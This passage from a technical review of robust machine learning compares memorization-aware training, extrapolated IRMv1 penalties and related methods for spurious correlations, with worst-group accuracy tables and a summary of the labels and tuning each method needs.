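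The same reasoning applies to the noisy labels of Colored MNIST. If the held-out network predicts from colour alone, the output that minimizes the expected loss favours the digit's class by log 3 and ignores colour. But if the held-out network also uses the digit, the adjustment already contains some of the digit's information, so learning it reduces the main network's loss by less. The held-out network therefore has to be biased towards spurious features. The paper uses cross-risk minimization, which trains two networks on random halves of the data, encourages this bias in both and uses each to predict the other's half.

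The table compares worst-group accuracy when the researchers had group labels for the validation set and when they inferred the groups from the held-out network's mistakes. Group DRO also used group labels for training.

| Method | Validation groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Known | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO | Known | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
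| Memorization-aware training | Known | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| ERM | Inferred | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Memorization-aware training | Inferred | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

The method matched or slightly exceeded group DRO without using group labels in training. When the validation groups were inferred, it kept most of its lead over ERM on three datasets, but on CivilComments that lead fell to less than a point.

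The researchers also estimated how much the network's confidence in each training label would fall if they trained it without that example. On Waterbirds, the estimated drop under ERM was larger for the minority groups, as expected if the network had memorized the exceptions. Under memorization-aware training, the estimated drops were smaller overall and similar for majority and minority groups.

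A network can still memorize its training set under this loss, because a large enough output outweighs any fixed adjustment. When margins are large, the adjustment acts like a fixed weight on each example's loss, and such weights don't change the solution that a linear classifier approaches on separable data. The method therefore probably depends on stopping before training reaches that limit, and its algorithm does stop where worst-group accuracy on the validation set is highest.

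### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis keep the penalty on the training data but apply it to hypothetical environments. REx already does this for losses. Because the loss is an average over examples, doubling one environment's loss and subtracting another's gives the loss in an environment beyond the first. Extrapolating this way from the 90% and 80% environments of Colored MNIST gives environments at 100% and 70%.

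The IRMv1 penalty squares an average gradient, so it doesn't combine across environments in this way. Yoshida and Slavakis instead square the gradient for each example and then average:

Jₑ = average over environment e of |gradient of one example's loss|²

One of their two penalties is the largest value an extrapolated combination of the Jₑ can take. The other is the sum of the Jₑ plus a multiple of their variance.

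Both penalties are still zero when the total loss is zero, provided the loss is differentiable. Each example's loss is then at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. All the Jₑ are therefore zero, and so are their variance and any extrapolation from them. If each example's loss is L-smooth in the classifier, Jₑ is at most 2L times the loss in environment e, as with the original penalty, so Jₑ is small when that loss is small. When all examples have the same margin, the new and old penalties are equal.

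In one respect, the new penalties favour memorization more. Squaring each gradient first prevents the cancellation that gives an imperfect invariant predictor zero IRMv1 penalty. On the two-bit version of Colored MNIST with the logistic loss, Jₑ has these values:

| Predictor | 90% environment | 80% environment |
|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Colour only | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Memorizer with every margin equal to 5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

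As long as the network doesn't memorize, both penalties are still lower when it relies on the digit than when it relies on colour. But both are lower for a confident memorizer than for the ideal invariant predictor, whatever features the memorizer uses on new images.

The experiments suggest that the method helps for other reasons. A linear regression with ten weights cannot memorize 1,000 examples per environment, yet extrapolation still reduced the average squared error of the weights on the invariant features from 0.80 to 0.22 when the environments were similar. On Colored MNIST, the variance version improved on IRMv1 by 3.4 points with ResNet-18 but by only 0.2 with a much smaller network. This version may therefore also delay memorization in large networks, perhaps because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily early in training.

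The extrapolation is also small compared with the shift to the test environment. On the image datasets, Yoshida and Slavakis limited negative coefficients to −1, which gives a range of 70% to 100%. Reaching the test environment's 10% would take a coefficient of −7.

### Data, labels and tuning

These methods differ most in the labels they need. An environment label records where an example came from, which a hospital usually has on file. A group label records the spurious feature itself, so someone must identify that feature and then annotate it.

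| Method | Data | Extra labels | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 with regularization | No extra data | Environment of every training example | Penalty weight, weight decay, stopping time |
| Regularized group DRO | No extra data | Group of every training and validation example | Weight decay, stopping time, size adjustment |
| Two-phase algorithm | Part of the training set reserved for the second phase | Environment of every training example | Size of the split, and the penalty weight if a penalty replaces the constraint |
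| Last-layer retraining | A balanced held-out set, about 500 images for Waterbirds | Group of every held-out example | Strength of the sparsity penalty |
| Memorization-aware training | No extra data, but two additional networks to train | None for training; validation groups help | Temperature of the held-out predictions, stopping time |
| Penalty extrapolation | No extra data | Environment of every training example | Penalty weight, amount of extrapolation |

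Tuning often requires group labels even when training does not. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that almost every method for handling spurious correlations uses group-labelled examples to choose its settings. They recommend also using those examples to fit the model.
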